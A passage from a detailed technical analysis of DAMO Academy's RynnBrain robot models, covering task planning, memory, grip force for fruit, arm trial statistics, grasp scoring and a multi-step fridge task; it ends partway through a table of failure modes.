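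Table bussing is a fairer comparison because no model was given demonstrations of it. RynnBrain-Plan still had an advantage, since it had been trained on DAMO's answer format and on working through a long task one step at a time. The larger RynnBrain-Plan's 40-point lead over Gemini on the hard version is the best evidence that it can plan a task it wasn't trained on.

### Why the smaller model did better on fruit

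The 8B model beat the 30B model on all three fruit instructions, possibly because the 30B model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, fewer than the 8B model. Dang and colleagues also found that the 30B model did not beat the 8B models at navigation early in training, and suggested that navigation might not make full use of the 30B model's mixture of experts. Both versions of ByteDance's planner are dense, and the 32-billion-parameter version beat the 7-billion-parameter one on all eight test sets.

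However, the 30B RynnBrain-Plan did far better at table bussing and the two harder desk tasks, so a shortage of active parameters can't be the whole explanation. Weaker perception is also an unlikely explanation, because before the planning demonstrations, the basic 30B model scored slightly higher than the 8B model at marking free areas (59.4 to 56.2) and drawing boxes (83.9 to 81.6).

The gap on fruit may be partly or entirely due to chance. On the easy instruction, the 8B model averaged 100, so all five of its attempts were perfect. The 30B model's average of 85 could come from four perfect attempts and one that broke down after a quarter of the sub-tasks. If the two models were equally good, a single failure among the ten attempts would be the 30B model's half the time. But the 30B model could also have averaged 85 by falling a little short on all five attempts, and equally good models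 would produce that split by chance only once in 252 times. DAMO publishes only the averages, not the results of individual attempts, so either is possible.

Five attempts per model are enough to show that the 30B model is better at the hard version of table bussing, where it scored 100 and the 8B model scored 30. An average of 30 allows at most one perfect attempt in five, so the 8B model had at least four flawed attempts, while the 30B model had none. If the models were equally good, all the flawed attempts would be the 8B model's at most once in 42 times.

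These odds assume that the attempts are independent. DAMO's general test settings turn off random sampling, so a model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same images and text. Differences between attempts would then come from the scene and the person's movements. Dang and colleagues say they rearranged the objects between trials of RynnBrain-VLA, but they don't say whether they did so for the planner. If the fruit started in the same places each time, the five attempts show how a model handles one arrangement.

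With three wins out of three, the 8B model plausibly has a real advantage on fruit sorting, but the evidence is weak. There is much stronger evidence for choosing the 30B model for a household task without demonstrations.

### What other planners pass to a controller

The planner in Hi Robot passes only words to the controller. It runs every second, or immediately when the user says something, so it can replace a command before the controller has finished carrying it out. *A0* (2025) instead passes on a contact point on the object and the path to follow after contact. Its model learned from 1 million contact points before fine-tuning on annotated paths. The output describes the object rather than the robot, and the same approach ran on four robot systems, from Franka, Kinova, Realman and Dobot.

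RynnBrain-Plan combines the two, using words for the action and coordinates for the place. However, coordinates go out of date. If someone moves the orange after the planner has answered, the box surrounds empty table until the planner answers again, whereas "pick up the orange" would still make sense.

ByteDance's planner also talks to the user. Its training includes scenes with an apple, an orange and a pear in which the user asks for "a fruit" to be put into the basket, and a good response is to ask which one. The planner also learns that if a user interrupts while the gripper is holding something, it should have the object put back on the table and make a new plan. As in DAMO's tests, the controller can be a person or a VLA.

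*Robix* also describes how a planner's answer can contradict its reasoning, a weakness relevant to any planner that reasons in words first. After its initial fine-tuning, the model could reason correctly that a tissue belonged in the bin and then write a sub-task about a paper cup. ByteDance added a stage of trial-and-reward training in which another language model penalised such mismatches. After this stage, which also included general visual reasoning problems, the 7-billion-parameter planner's accuracy on the scripts with new tasks and objects rose from 77.1 to 85.4 per cent.

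These accuracies are not comparable with DAMO's task progress, because the planner in ByteDance's test gets an error-free history before every step, even if its previous answer was wrong. In DAMO's test, as on a real table, an apple in the wrong row stays there unless the planner corrects it. If any mistake made the whole task fail, a planner that chose correctly 86.8 per cent of the time would complete a 12-step task in only about 18 per cent of attempts (0.868¹² ≈ 0.18).

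DAMO has not published a repeat of that test for RynnBrain 1.1. Li and colleagues report adding planning data from Galaxea recordings, with overall instructions that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from the listed sub-tasks. Their real-robot tests measure RynnBrain-VLA, so they do not show whether the new data improved the planning.

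## What the robot must remember

A planner that receives only the current camera image can locate each piece of fruit but cannot determine how it got there. If the robot has put one of two oranges in its row, the image shows two oranges on a table, with nothing to mark one of them as already sorted.

A robot doing household work may need to remember three kinds of things: where it saw an object, which steps of a task it has done, and how a particular home is arranged, which takes days or weeks to learn. *Ego4D* (2021), which presents a large collection of first-person video, borrows a similar distinction from the psychologist Endel Tulving. Episodic memory covers specific experiences, such as who sat next to you on a flight, and semantic memory covers facts, such as the capital of France. A robot would use episodic memory to recall where a plate was at noon, and something closer to semantic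 memory to know that a family keeps its plates to the left of the sink.

### Which memory each task needs

| Task | What the current image may not show | What the robot has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting fruit in plain view | Which pieces are finished, and where each row should run | Steps done |
| Returning a plate to its old place | Where the plate came from | Where the plate was |
| Finding milk behind a closed door | The milk | Where the milk was, or how this home is arranged |
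| Resuming after an interruption | The original goal, and any finished step that left no trace | The goal and the steps done |

The plate could belong in more than one row. If the robot picked it up two minutes ago, its record of steps includes the pick-up. If a person carried the plate to the table while the robot watched, only the robot's video shows where it came from. If the plate was already on the table when the robot was switched on, the robot has to know where plates are kept in that home. DAMO's clip of a robot returning a plate has no description that identifies which case it shows.

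A robot can look for milk in the fridge of a kitchen it has never seen, because its language model has learned from text that people keep milk there. Memory helps it find the right shelf, or recall that someone finished the last carton at breakfast.

### Earlier frames stay in the input

RynnBrain "remembers" an object by processing earlier video frames that show it, which are part of the same input as the question. It has no separate store of memories. When the model converts the frames into tokens, it adds a code for each frame's place in time.

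RynnBrain's answers, and the questions put to it, can refer to earlier frames by number. In DAMO's chopsticks example, the answer places the container in frame 2 and the metal rack in frame 5. In another example, Dang and colleagues mark one object in frame 0 and another in frame 2 and ask how far apart they are, and the answer is 1.02 metres. In a third example, which is close to the plate task, the model is asked where the person wearing the camera put a steel container and where they took it from. It answers that the container is on the table and came from the cabinet below.

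A robot arm can't act directly on a point in an old frame, because if the camera has moved since then, the same coordinates mark a different part of the room. Either software has to correct for the camera's movement, or the model has to find the place again in the current view. RynnBrain-Plan was trained on the second method, because its demonstrations mark positions only on the last frame of each turn. To return a plate, it would have to work out from earlier frames where the plate was, then mark that empty spot in the newest frame, so the spot has to be in view.

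### How far back the frames reach

DAMO samples video at two frames a second. Its tests allow at most 512 frames, and the training of RynnBrain-CoP and RynnBrain-Nav allowed 2,048.

512 / 2 = 256 seconds, or about 4.3 minutes

2,048 / 2 = 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes

In the tests, a longer video still gets 512 evenly spaced frames, so the gaps grow and short actions can fall between frames. The last column below gives the chance that at least one frame lands within an action lasting two seconds, a typical length for one of the planner's sub-tasks.

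| Length of video | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a two-second action |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 minutes | 0.5 seconds | 100% |
| 17 minutes | 2 seconds | 100% |
| 1 hour | 7 seconds | 28% |
| 8 hours | 56 seconds | 4% |

Sampling video frames sparsely harms the robot's memory of where things are less than its memory of actions. A plate that stays in view for half an hour appears in many frames, even if none of them shows the hand that put it there.

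The frames also lose detail. DAMO's tests limit a video to 24,576 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves 48 blocks for each of 512 frames. An image of 1,280 by 720 pixels covers 900 blocks, so it would have to shrink to about 288 by 160 pixels to fit. In the earlier camera example, an orange one metre away would then be about 16 pixels wide, half the width of a block. With one token per block, each frame gets at most 48 tokens, or half that if the encoder combines neighbouring frames in pairs, as Qwen's video encoders do.

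The 17-minute figure leaves even fewer tokens per frame. RynnBrain-CoP and RynnBrain-Nav were trained with a limit of 16,384 tokens, so 2,048 frames would get an average of eight tokens each, with none left for the question.

These limits are settings, and a developer with enough computing power could raise them. The clips in RynnBrain-Bench are too short to reach them.

### The planner's record of past steps

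RynnBrain-Plan's second mechanism is its conversation history, which keeps earlier images and the planner's own sentences available. Dang and colleagues call it an "explicit memory buffer". In the example with four pieces of fruit, the history at the third sub-task includes the instruction to put the first orange down at (300, 200), so the planner can identify which orange is finished and where the row begins.

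This is a compact way to remember. A task with 12 sub-tasks adds 12 short sentences and their accompanying views, while four minutes of continuous video takes up all 512 frames. The sentences also leave out everything irrelevant to the task.

The record contains the planner's instructions, which may differ from what happened. If the gripper drops the orange on the way, the instruction to place it stays in the record, and the planner has to detect the mistake from the next image.

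DAMO tested the value of this record with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what the part contributes. Dang and colleagues trained versions of RynnBrain-Plan only on single-turn examples, each with one request and one answer. These are the task progress scores for sorting fruit, with a person as the controller:

| Instruction | 8B, single-turn | 8B, with history | 30B, single-turn | 30B, with history |
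|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 | 100 | 75 | 85 |
| Medium | 20 | 100 | 30 | 91 |
| Hard | 0 | 75 | 0 | 62 |

The gap is very large on the medium instruction, probably in part because a planner without history can get stuck. It may pick up an orange that is already in place, put it back, receive nearly the same picture as before, and repeat its answer.

But forgetting can't easily explain the scores of 0. A 0 means all five attempts ended with no sub-task completed. Before the first sub-task there is no history, so both versions have the same information, and the single-turn version should at least manage to move one piece of fruit. Perhaps it moved some and then undid its work every time. Single-turn training may also have left the model worse at following the harder instructions from the first step.

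The results for clearing a table raise the same doubt. The single-turn models scored 90 and 95 with two forks, two pens, a plate and a pen holder on the table, but both scored 0 when a second plate and two cups were added. Three more objects make it harder to keep track of a task, but they shouldn't make its first step impossible.

The comparison therefore isolates the training format, of which memory is only one part. A cleaner test would delete the history of the planner trained on conversations while it works, but Dang and colleagues don't report one. The record of past steps very probably matters a great deal, but this comparison can't show that memory alone caused the 80-point gap between the two 8B models on the medium instruction.

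### QAEgo4D and the limits of recall

QAEgo4D tests a different kind of memory, using questions about first-person videos from the Ego4D collection. Each question comes with an answer and the stretch of video that contains it. The test videos average 310 seconds, according to *Exo2Ego* (2025). *CapMem* (2026), which introduces another memory benchmark, illustrates the difficulty with the question "Where did I leave my keys?" To answer it, a system has to find a short span in a long recording, using what the object is, where it was, what the person did and when.

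The 8-billion-parameter RynnBrain scored 43.9 on QAEgo4D, and its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 44.0. The two 30-billion-parameter models tied at 47.3. Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 46.9, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 42.1. DAMO used open-ended questions and had a language model grade each answer from 0 to 5. *Retrieval-Augmented Online Textual Memory for Episodic Memory Video Question Answering* (2026) notes that there is also a multiple-choice version. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

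The lack of improvement is surprising because DAMO's training data included QAEgo4D material. It also included material from EgoTaskQA, another set of questions about first-person videos, and the 8B model's score on that set rose from 57.8 to 72.5.

Low resolution could explain why RynnBrain and Qwen3-VL both score low, since a bunch of keys could easily disappear in a frame of 48 blocks. It would affect both models alike, but it might have hidden a small improvement. The limit of 512 frames is probably not the cause, because it still provides a frame every 0.6 seconds for a 310-second video.

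This result is compatible with the ablation because the two tests measure different things. In QAEgo4D, a model has to find a few relevant seconds in five minutes of video, while RynnBrain-Plan gets a short list of its own instructions, all of them relevant. Qwen3-VL could already answer questions about video, and DAMO's general training did not measurably improve the kind of recall that QAEgo4D requires. RynnBrain-Plan got its record of steps after that training, from the conversation format and 300 demonstrations.

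DAMO's training helped the model use earlier frames in some ways. RynnBrain-8B beat its base model by almost 11 points on VSI-Bench's questions about indoor videos, and by 19 on DAMO's own grounding questions, which include choosing a frame. But to return a plate, the robot must work out where it was before someone moved it, which is harder than finding a frame in which the plate is visible.

Li and colleagues kept QAEgo4D in the training data for RynnBrain 1.1 but did not publish results on it, so it is unclear whether the newer models recall events better.

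### The claims about a first and about interruptions

DAMO's launch publicity claimed more than DAMO had measured. According to the Huanqiu report, RynnBrain gives robots spatio-temporal memory for the first time. The report also describes a robot that has to interrupt task A to do task B, remembers the state of A in time and space, and returns to A afterwards. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba (阿里巴巴) DAMO Academy Releases RynnBrain Embodied AI Model*, repeated both claims in English. Liu's article for Alibaba makes neither claim and mentions only "spatiotemporal understanding".

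The claim to be first is wrong as it stands. *RoboMemory*, from August 2025, describes a robot system with separate modules for spatial, temporal, episodic and semantic memory. 邓 (2026), in *具身记忆赛道持续升温，长记忆迎来新 SOTA*, an overview of robot memory, describes two systems from 2024. ReMEmbR turns long videos of a robot's travels into a searchable memory. DynaMem updates a robot's memory when objects move, and robots using it picked up and placed such objects 70 per cent of the time, more than twice the rate of a system with a fixed memory. *Episodic Memory Question Answering* (2022) built a top-down map of a home from video so that an assistant in glasses could say where it last saw the keys.

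Among models in general, RynnBrain also wasn't the first to point at things in earlier frames. DAMO's training data includes 222,000 video-pointing examples made for Molmo2, an open vision-language model that came out before RynnBrain.

The claim about interruptions is more plausible, but DAMO has published no measurement of it. The planner's standard prompt has space for only one goal. For the robot to resume task A after task B, the software around the planner would have to keep both tasks in one conversation, or save the first conversation and reload it. Neither would be difficult, but the February and July reports don't describe either method, and none of their robot tests includes an interruption. ByteDance's 2025 test, in which users interrupted, comes closer, but it scored single next steps rather than a robot's return to an unfinished task.

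Another company's demonstration shows how hard it is to tell by watching whether a robot that resumes a task remembers where it left off. 北京日报's *京企破解机器人“大脑”关键难题* (2026) describes Moz1, a robot from Spirit AI, tidying a mock living room at a trade fair. A visitor threw a ball of paper in front of it. The robot paused, put the paper in a bin, and went back to collecting toys by the sofa. Because the remaining toys were still in plain view, a robot that kept only the instruction to tidy the room could have done the same.

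A better test would use steps that leave no visible trace. For example, a robot could be asked to put a spoonful of sugar in each of three cups of tea and be interrupted after the second. Once the sugar has dissolved, the cups look the same, and a robot with no record of what it has done may sweeten one twice or skip one. Comparing the number of these mistakes over 20 trials, with and without the interruption, would test whether the robot can resume the task.

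### Knowing a home for days

RynnBrain retains nothing from frames or conversation once they leave its input, because using the model doesn't change its parameters. A robot that worked in a kitchen on Monday would have no information about it on Tuesday unless other software had saved some. Dang and colleagues list "memory modules" as a separate component of future robot systems, alongside a model like RynnBrain.

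Other groups are building such modules, including LT-Mem, which won the best-paper award at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference. 邓 explains that LT-Mem stores each object's past positions across visits and estimates how readily the object moves to decide whether a new sighting should replace an old one. The evaluation covered two indoor scenes and one outdoor scene, with ten visits to each. LT-Mem still has trouble telling similar objects apart between visits, which would be a problem with a stack of matching plates.

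Stored knowledge also goes out of date. BetaMem, a memory system from a Chinese start-up, labels each record as observed, inferred, conflicting, expired or unknown, and uses an old sighting only as a clue about where to look. If the robot saw milk on the top shelf of the fridge yesterday, it should open the fridge and check that the milk is still there.

Tests over such periods are hard for models like the one behind RynnBrain. *R4DSG* (2026) reports results on 255 four-choice questions about objects in seven days of one person's first-person video. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B, from the same family as the models underlying RynnBrain 1.1, scored 29.8 per cent without a separate memory and 39.6 per cent with one that recorded objects and their relations over time. On questions about when something happened, the memory raised its score from 20.8 to 43.1 per cent.

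Memory for a single task has advanced faster. In robot tests by the research group OpenDriveLab, the NativeMEM system averaged 98.7, compared with 14.7 for π0.5. The group also measured NativeMEM's speed with up to 5,000 past frames, which would cover about 42 minutes at RynnBrain's sampling rate. But adding memory doesn't always help, since a rival memory system, Mem-0, averaged 0.0 in the same tests, below π0.5.

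DAMO has published no results for RynnBrain on any test that spans several days. In July, Li and colleagues said they hope to combine RynnBrain with long-term memory.

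## Gripping fruit with the right force

The two press accounts of DAMO's fruit video, from PYMNTS and eWeek, don't mention force. It is easy to infer that the robot used the correct force, because it must have gripped the orange firmly enough to lift it into the basket.

A good grip can involve three abilities: choosing where and at what angle the fingers touch the fruit, closing the fingers until they hold it, and force control, which means measuring and adjusting how hard they press. A robot needs the first two to lift an orange, but many robots can do it without measuring force.

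### How hard the fingers have to press

Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of an orange, each with a force N. Friction lets each finger hold up a load of at most μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the finger and the peel. Lifting a mass m with an upward acceleration a takes a force of m(g + a), where g is 9.81 m/s². The orange stays in the grip if

2μN ≥ m(g + a)

The friction values in these examples are illustrative, because real ones depend on the finger pads, the surface and any moisture.

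| Object | Mass | μ | Force per finger, steady | Force per finger, accelerating at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry orange | 0.2 kg | 0.5 | 2.0 N | 2.6 N |
| Wet orange | 0.2 kg | 0.25 | 3.9 N | 5.1 N |
| Half-full milk carton | 0.5 kg | 0.4 | 6.1 N | 8.0 N |
| Full milk carton | 1 kg | 0.4 | 12.3 N | 16.0 N |

The two cartons look the same from outside, but one needs twice the grip force of the other. The force needed varies much less between oranges, so a developer could set the gripper to 10 N for every orange, wet or dry, without measuring anything, as long as that doesn't damage the fruit.

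### How much force fruit can take

For Fuji apples, *Learning-Based Slip Detection for Robotic Fruit Grasping and Manipulation under Leaf Interference* gives a limit of 0.31 megapascals, above which the skin and flesh suffer irreversible damage. A megapascal is one newton per square millimetre, so the greatest safe force depends on the area of contact:

maximum force = 0.31 × contact area in mm²

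A soft pad touching the apple over a square centimetre could press with 31 N if the pressure were even. On a round fruit, the pressure peaks in the middle of the contact. In the textbook case of two elastic bodies, the peak is 1.5 times the average, which lowers the force limit to about 21 N. A hard edge touching only 10 mm² would reach the pressure limit at 3 N. Holding a 0.2 kg apple takes about 2 N per finger at μ = 0.5, which is roughly a tenth of the padded gripper's limit but close to the hard-edged gripper's.

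Tomatoes leave less room for error. *Design and simulation of a gripper structure of cluster tomato* treats forces up to 5 N as harmless. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, two fingers would each need 2.9 N to hold the simulation's 300-gram tomato, so the limit is less than twice the force needed. The simulated three-finger gripper applied 12.5 N at first contact, and the force fell below 5 N within a second. The designers concluded that their gripper protects the fruit, but the initial peak is two and a half times their own limit. A gripper that closes too fast can damage the fruit even if its final grip is gentle.

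There is less evidence about oranges, but it suggests they are easy to handle. *Design and experimental investigation of the grasping system* describes trials in Harbin with a soft gripper driven by air pressure. Above a certain pressure, squeezing harder barely improved the success rate but dented tender skins. Apples and oranges suffered minimal damage, although the researchers judged this by eye and ran a proper damage test only on tomatoes. The main difficulty with small oranges was that they slid upward as the grip tightened.

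A fruit's appearance is not a reliable sign of how much force it can withstand. *Next-Generation Harvester Technologies*, a review of research on fruit damage, reports that kiwifruit lose stiffness mainly because they soften with age, so two of the same size can need different handling. It also covers a study of Korla pears in which damage sped up internal decay. Such damage might not be visible until well after a robot video ends.

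### Ways to keep a grip gentle

| Method | What the developer sets | What the robot has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Position control | The gap between the fingers | Finger position |
| Compliant fingers | The gap, plus the softness of the material | Finger position |
| Motor-current limit | The most effort the motor may use | Motor current |
| Impedance control | A target position and an artificial stiffness | Position, and often force or torque |
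| Touch sensing | A target pressure, or a reaction to slipping | Pressure or slip at the fingertips |

Under position control, the gripper closes to a set gap whatever is between its fingers. The force that results is roughly

F = k × d

where d is how much narrower the gap is than the fruit, and k is the combined stiffness of fruit and fingers. With hard fingers, k might be 10 N per millimetre, so misjudging an orange's width by 2 mm changes the force by 20 N. With soft fingers and a k of 1 N per millimetre, the same mistake changes it by 2 N. Compliant fingers therefore make a crude command safe.

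Whether a gripper should limit its force or its fingertip travel depends on how the object gets damaged. *Modeling of a Soft-Rigid Gripper Actuated by a Linear-Extension Soft Pneumatic Actuator* describes a gripper that stopped at a calculated force of 2 N for a raw egg and a light bulb, because too much force cracks them. For bread and cake, it stopped after 3 mm of fingertip travel, because squashing ruins them. The researchers chose the limits by finding the least force or travel that would lift each object reliably, so an egg may well survive more than 2 N.

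Limiting a motor's current limits the grip force because torque is roughly proportional to current. When the fruit stops the closing fingers, the current rises to the limit and the controller holds it there. Friction in the gears makes the force inexact, but the fingertips need no sensors. A soft pneumatic gripper limits its force through air pressure instead.

Impedance control makes a motorised finger or arm behave like a spring with a damper:

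F = K(x₀ − x) − Dv

Here x₀ is the target position, x the actual position, v the speed, K the stiffness and D the damping. Software can lower K just before contact so the finger gives way when it meets the fruit. In *Grasping Force Optimization and DDPG Impedance Control for Apple Picking Robot End-Effector*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) first used the friction condition and the balance of forces to calculate the smallest force that would hold an apple stably. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to vary the impedance during the grasp.

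Touch sensors let a robot start with a light grip and tighten it only if necessary. The apple gripper in *Learning-Based Slip Detection for Robotic Fruit Grasping and Manipulation under Leaf Interference* works this way. If a finger detects slipping, its motor presses harder and the gripper checks again, making at most three adjustments. The developers had already used force sensors to tune the motors' rotation so that the pressure would stay below 0.31 megapascals.

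An ordinary electric gripper with none of these measures will probably cause some damage, according to *Research Progress on Low Damage Grasping*, a review covering fruit, vegetables and meat. But the measures can be as simple as rubber pads and a current limit equivalent to 10 N, which would be enough for every orange in the friction table. A robot with that equipment would look just as careful on video as one with tactile sensors.

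### Force and touch in RynnBrain-VLA

Dang and colleagues describe no force or touch input for DAMO's own controller, RynnBrain-VLA. The only input that could include force is the arm's state, and they don't list what it contains. In Hi Robot, the arm's state consists of the joint and gripper positions. Franka's arms have torque sensors in their joints, so DAMO could have included force readings.

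The July version's outputs are easier to check. Li and colleagues draw every robot's outputs from the same list of 81 numbers: 14 for arm joints, 18 for the position and orientation of the ends of the arms, 2 for grippers, 40 for the joints of dexterous hands, 4 for the torso and 3 for the head. None of the 81 is labelled as a force. Each gripper gets one number, and the gripper's own electronics determine how much force that number produces.

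The training method doesn't supply the missing information either. In the standard form of flow matching, training mixes a recorded chunk of commands, A, with random numbers, ε:

x = (1 − τ)ε + τA

The value τ runs from 0, where x is pure noise, to 1, where x is the recorded movement. The network's output v should match the shift from noise to movement, so training reduces

|v − (A − ε)|²

If the recorded gripper command is 0.6 and the random number is −0.4, the correct shift is 1.0. The penalty depends only on how closely the output matches the recording, so a recording in which the person crushed the bread would also count as a correct example.

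The model can still learn a gentle grip this way. A person controlling the robot remotely will usually stop closing the gripper once the bread is secure, and the recording includes how far they closed it. The model then learns to close the gripper by a similar amount on similar objects. This works less well for a ripe tomato the size of an orange if the recordings contain only oranges.

Flow matching is well suited to objects with many good grips. A network that outputs a single best guess tends to average the options. In *Real-Time Grasp Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Redmon and Angelova trained such a network to predict grasps from images. Averaging worked for long, thin objects such as markers and rolling pins, but it failed for flying discs. It would also fail for a bowl, because the average of the grips around the rim is in the empty middle. Flow matching starts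 from random numbers, so different starting numbers can lead to grips at different points on the rim.

Cameras might partly replace touch, because soft fingers and soft fruit visibly change shape under pressure. *VTAM* (2026), which presents a model combining vision and touch, cites earlier work that estimated contact force from images of a compliant hand. RynnBrain-VLA would have few pixels to work with, because DAMO shrinks its images to 384 pixels on the short side. With the example camera from the section on perception, an orange one metre away would be about 38 pixels wide, or roughly 2 mm per pixel. A camera on the robot's wrist would capture much more detail, but DAMO doesn't say where its three cameras are.

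Timing is another constraint. The July version predicts 32 steps of movement at once and starts a new prediction every five steps. If each step lasts one cycle of its 30 Hz control loop, a new prediction starts every sixth of a second. An orange in free fall drops 14 cm in that time. A slipping orange falls more slowly at first, but the gripper would still need to react quickly on its own to catch it, or grip with enough extra force to prevent slipping.

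### The 30 arm trials

Dang and colleagues tested RynnBrain-VLA on three tasks, with ten attempts at each. One task was to pick up bread, and another was to pick up a bowl. Both used four objects from two categories, with most of the objects in one category. The mixed task used six objects, split evenly between categories. For comparison, DAMO fine-tuned π0.5 and a Qwen3-VL model with the same design and data format as RynnBrain-VLA.

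The report gives rates, which convert to whole numbers of attempts. Two entries for RynnBrain-VLA read "8.0", but the overall rate shows that they should be 0.8.

| Controller | Lifted any object | Touched the right object first | Lifted the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA | 24 of 30 (0.80) | 29 of 30 (0.97) | 23 of 30 (0.77) |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned | 18 of 30 (0.60) | 30 of 30 (1.00) | 18 of 30 (0.60) |
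| π0.5, fine-tuned | 20 of 30 (0.67) | 17 of 30 (0.57) | 14 of 30 (0.47) |

RynnBrain-VLA lifted the right object eight times with bread, seven times with bowls and eight times in the mixed task. Qwen3-VL did so seven, five and six times, and π0.5 did so five, five and four times.

Thirty attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the count reasonably well. For a measured rate p over n attempts, the Wilson method puts its ends at

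(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The estimated range for the success rate is 59 to 88 per cent for RynnBrain-VLA, 42 to 75 per cent for Qwen3-VL and 30 to 64 per cent for π0.5. If RynnBrain-VLA and Qwen3-VL were equally good, a gap of five or more successes would occur about 27 per cent of the time. If RynnBrain-VLA and π0.5 were equally good, a gap of nine or more would occur about 3 per cent of the time.

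Most of RynnBrain-VLA's failures happened after it had found the right object. In six of the 30 attempts it lifted nothing, and in one it lifted the wrong object. Qwen3-VL went to the right object every time but failed to lift it 12 times. π0.5 failed mainly by choosing the wrong object. Assuming every successful lift began with touching the right object, π0.5 succeeded in 14 of the 17 attempts in which it touched the right object (82 per cent), and RynnBrain-VLA in 23 of 29 (79 per cent). In these trials, RynnBrain-VLA was therefore better than π0.5 at going to the object it was told to pick up, but there is no sign that it grips better. DAMO had to adapt π0.5 to take coordinates written as text, which may have put the model at a disadvantage.

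Li and colleagues' July tests are stronger evidence that RynnBrain is a better starting point for a controller than Qwen. RynnBrain-VLA and a controller based on Qwen were trained on the same recordings with the same settings, then tested on three tasks with 20 attempts each. RynnBrain-VLA succeeded 52 times and the Qwen-based controller 36 times. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur less than once in 500 times. The biggest difference was in grabbing spatulas with a dexterous hand, where RynnBrain-VLA succeeded 19 times and the Qwen-based controller 10.

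None of these tests measured force. Dang and colleagues counted a lift as a success without scoring damage, so a lift that squashed the bread could still count. They also don't say why six attempts ended with nothing in the gripper. The fingers could have missed the object, pushed it away, or closed on it and let it slip, and only a slip is a grip problem. Bread and bowls are also poor substitutes for oranges, because bread gives way under the fingers and a bowl has a rim to hold, while a small orange can slide out of a grip that is too tight.

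### Scores for choosing a grasp

DAMO tested the basic RynnBrain models on choosing a grasp from a picture, without a robot. The model has to output the four corners of a rectangle, which show the gripper's position, angle and opening width.

| Model | Cornell | VMRD |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | 20.9 | 13.0 |
| RynnBrain-8B | 26.6 | 14.1 |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | 33.6 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.2 | 7.1 |
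| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 29.9 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.2 | 10.9 |

The Cornell dataset has 885 images of 240 objects, each with several grasps that people marked as good. VMRD is harder. Its images show two to five objects stacked together, and 450 of them are for testing, according to *A Single Multi-Task Deep Neural Network with Post-Processing for Object Detection* (2019).

Dang and colleagues don't say how they scored the answers. On Cornell, the usual rule accepts a rectangle if its angle is within 30 degrees of a marked grasp and its overlap with that grasp, calculated as in DAMO's grounding test, is above 25 per cent. Redmon and Angelova used this rule in 2014, and *VMGNet* still used it in 2024. The rule is lenient, since a rectangle with the right size and angle can be misplaced by up to 60 per cent of its length and still pass. For VMRD, *ROI-based Robotic Grasp Detection for Object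 Overlapping Scenes* (2018) also requires the software to name the object correctly and draw a box that matches it.

If DAMO followed the usual rule, RynnBrain-8B's score of 26.6 means that it chose an acceptable grasp for about a quarter of the Cornell images. That is above the 6.7 per cent that Redmon and Angelova report for chance, but far below the 88 per cent that their best network, a small specialised one, achieved 12 years earlier, even allowing for that network's advantages. It trained on other Cornell images and used depth as well as colour, while RynnBrain learned to predict grasps from about 1.3 million examples in a different collection, Grasp-Anything. If DAMO instead averaged the overlap, the score would mean that a typical rectangle was close to the pass mark, which is better but still imprecise.

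Alibaba DAMO Academy has since stopped using the rectangles. Li and colleagues argue that a rectangle's size depends on the gripper and on the habits of whoever labelled the data, and that a low overlap can penalise a grasp that would have worked. The several marked grasps in each Cornell image partly answer that objection. RynnBrain 1.1 predicts only a contact point and an angle, which it learned to do from 2.6 million examples. The model card lists this as a new feature, but there is no score to compare with the old one.

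These low scores matter less for fruit than they might seem to. RynnBrain-Plan passes the controller an affordance point instead of a rectangle, and the controller works out the gripper's angle and opening. An orange is also round, so most grip angles will work, while a flat carton or a mug handle leaves much less room for error.

### Controllers that use touch

Other groups have been adding force and touch to VLAs since at least 2025, and *TacForeSight* (2026) cites a series of these efforts. ForceVLA (2025) added a force-aware mixture of experts, and ForceVLA2 (2026) added combined control of force and position. Combined control would fill the gap in RynnBrain-VLA's list of 81 outputs by letting the model specify a target force as well as a target position.

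According to *TacVLA* (2026), touch sensors can measure such things as pressing and sideways forces, the spread of pressure, the shape of the surface and the first signs of slipping. Sensors such as GelSight, which film a soft surface from inside the fingertip, give detailed images of the contact but make the system more complex. *TacVLA* uses a compact grid of pressure sensors instead. It also cites earlier findings that touch helps most when the cameras have a poor view and during the last, fine stage of contact.

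Several newer systems try to predict touch. *Dream-Tac* (Lou, Cen and colleagues, 2026) compared camera and touch images from before and after contact, and tested its model on six tasks that depend on contact. *TacPAC* (2026) combines such predictions with real-time corrections to the movement, which addresses the delay between chunks of commands. *ForeTac-VLA* (September 2026) builds forecasts of touch into a VLA.

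Much of this work focuses on tasks such as inserting one part into another, where a camera cannot see the surfaces that meet. Putting oranges in a basket is easier, and a robot can do it well without touch. DAMO would need new recordings to add touch to RynnBrain-VLA. Li and colleagues say their demonstrations contain camera images, robot states, movements and instructions, but they don't mention touch readings.

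## Taking milk from a fridge as a multi-step task

Taking milk from a fridge requires a series of different actions, whereas putting four oranges in a basket repeats the same two actions four times. Most of the actions in the milk task also depend on the one before. The robot has to stand in the right place before it can open the door, and the door has to be open before it can find the carton.

Taking milk from a fridge requires at least eight steps when the robot starts across the kitchen. DAMO's milk clip is undocumented, so it is unclear how many of these steps the robot performed. It may have started within reach of the shelf, with the door already open.

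### Eight steps and how each can fail

| Step | Typical failure | How the robot could notice | How it could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach the fridge | It goes to the wrong place | No fridge in the camera image | Look around and choose a new route |
| Stop within reach | It is too far away, too close or at an angle | The handle is further off than the arm can reach | Move a few centimetres and measure again |
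| Open the door | The fingers slip off, or the seal holds | The edge of the door hasn't moved | Take a better grip and pull harder |
| Find the carton | A jar hides it, or the robot picks the juice | No match, or the wrong label | Look from another angle |
| Take it out | The carton knocks over a jar | The shelf looks different afterwards | Stop, put the carton back and clear a path |
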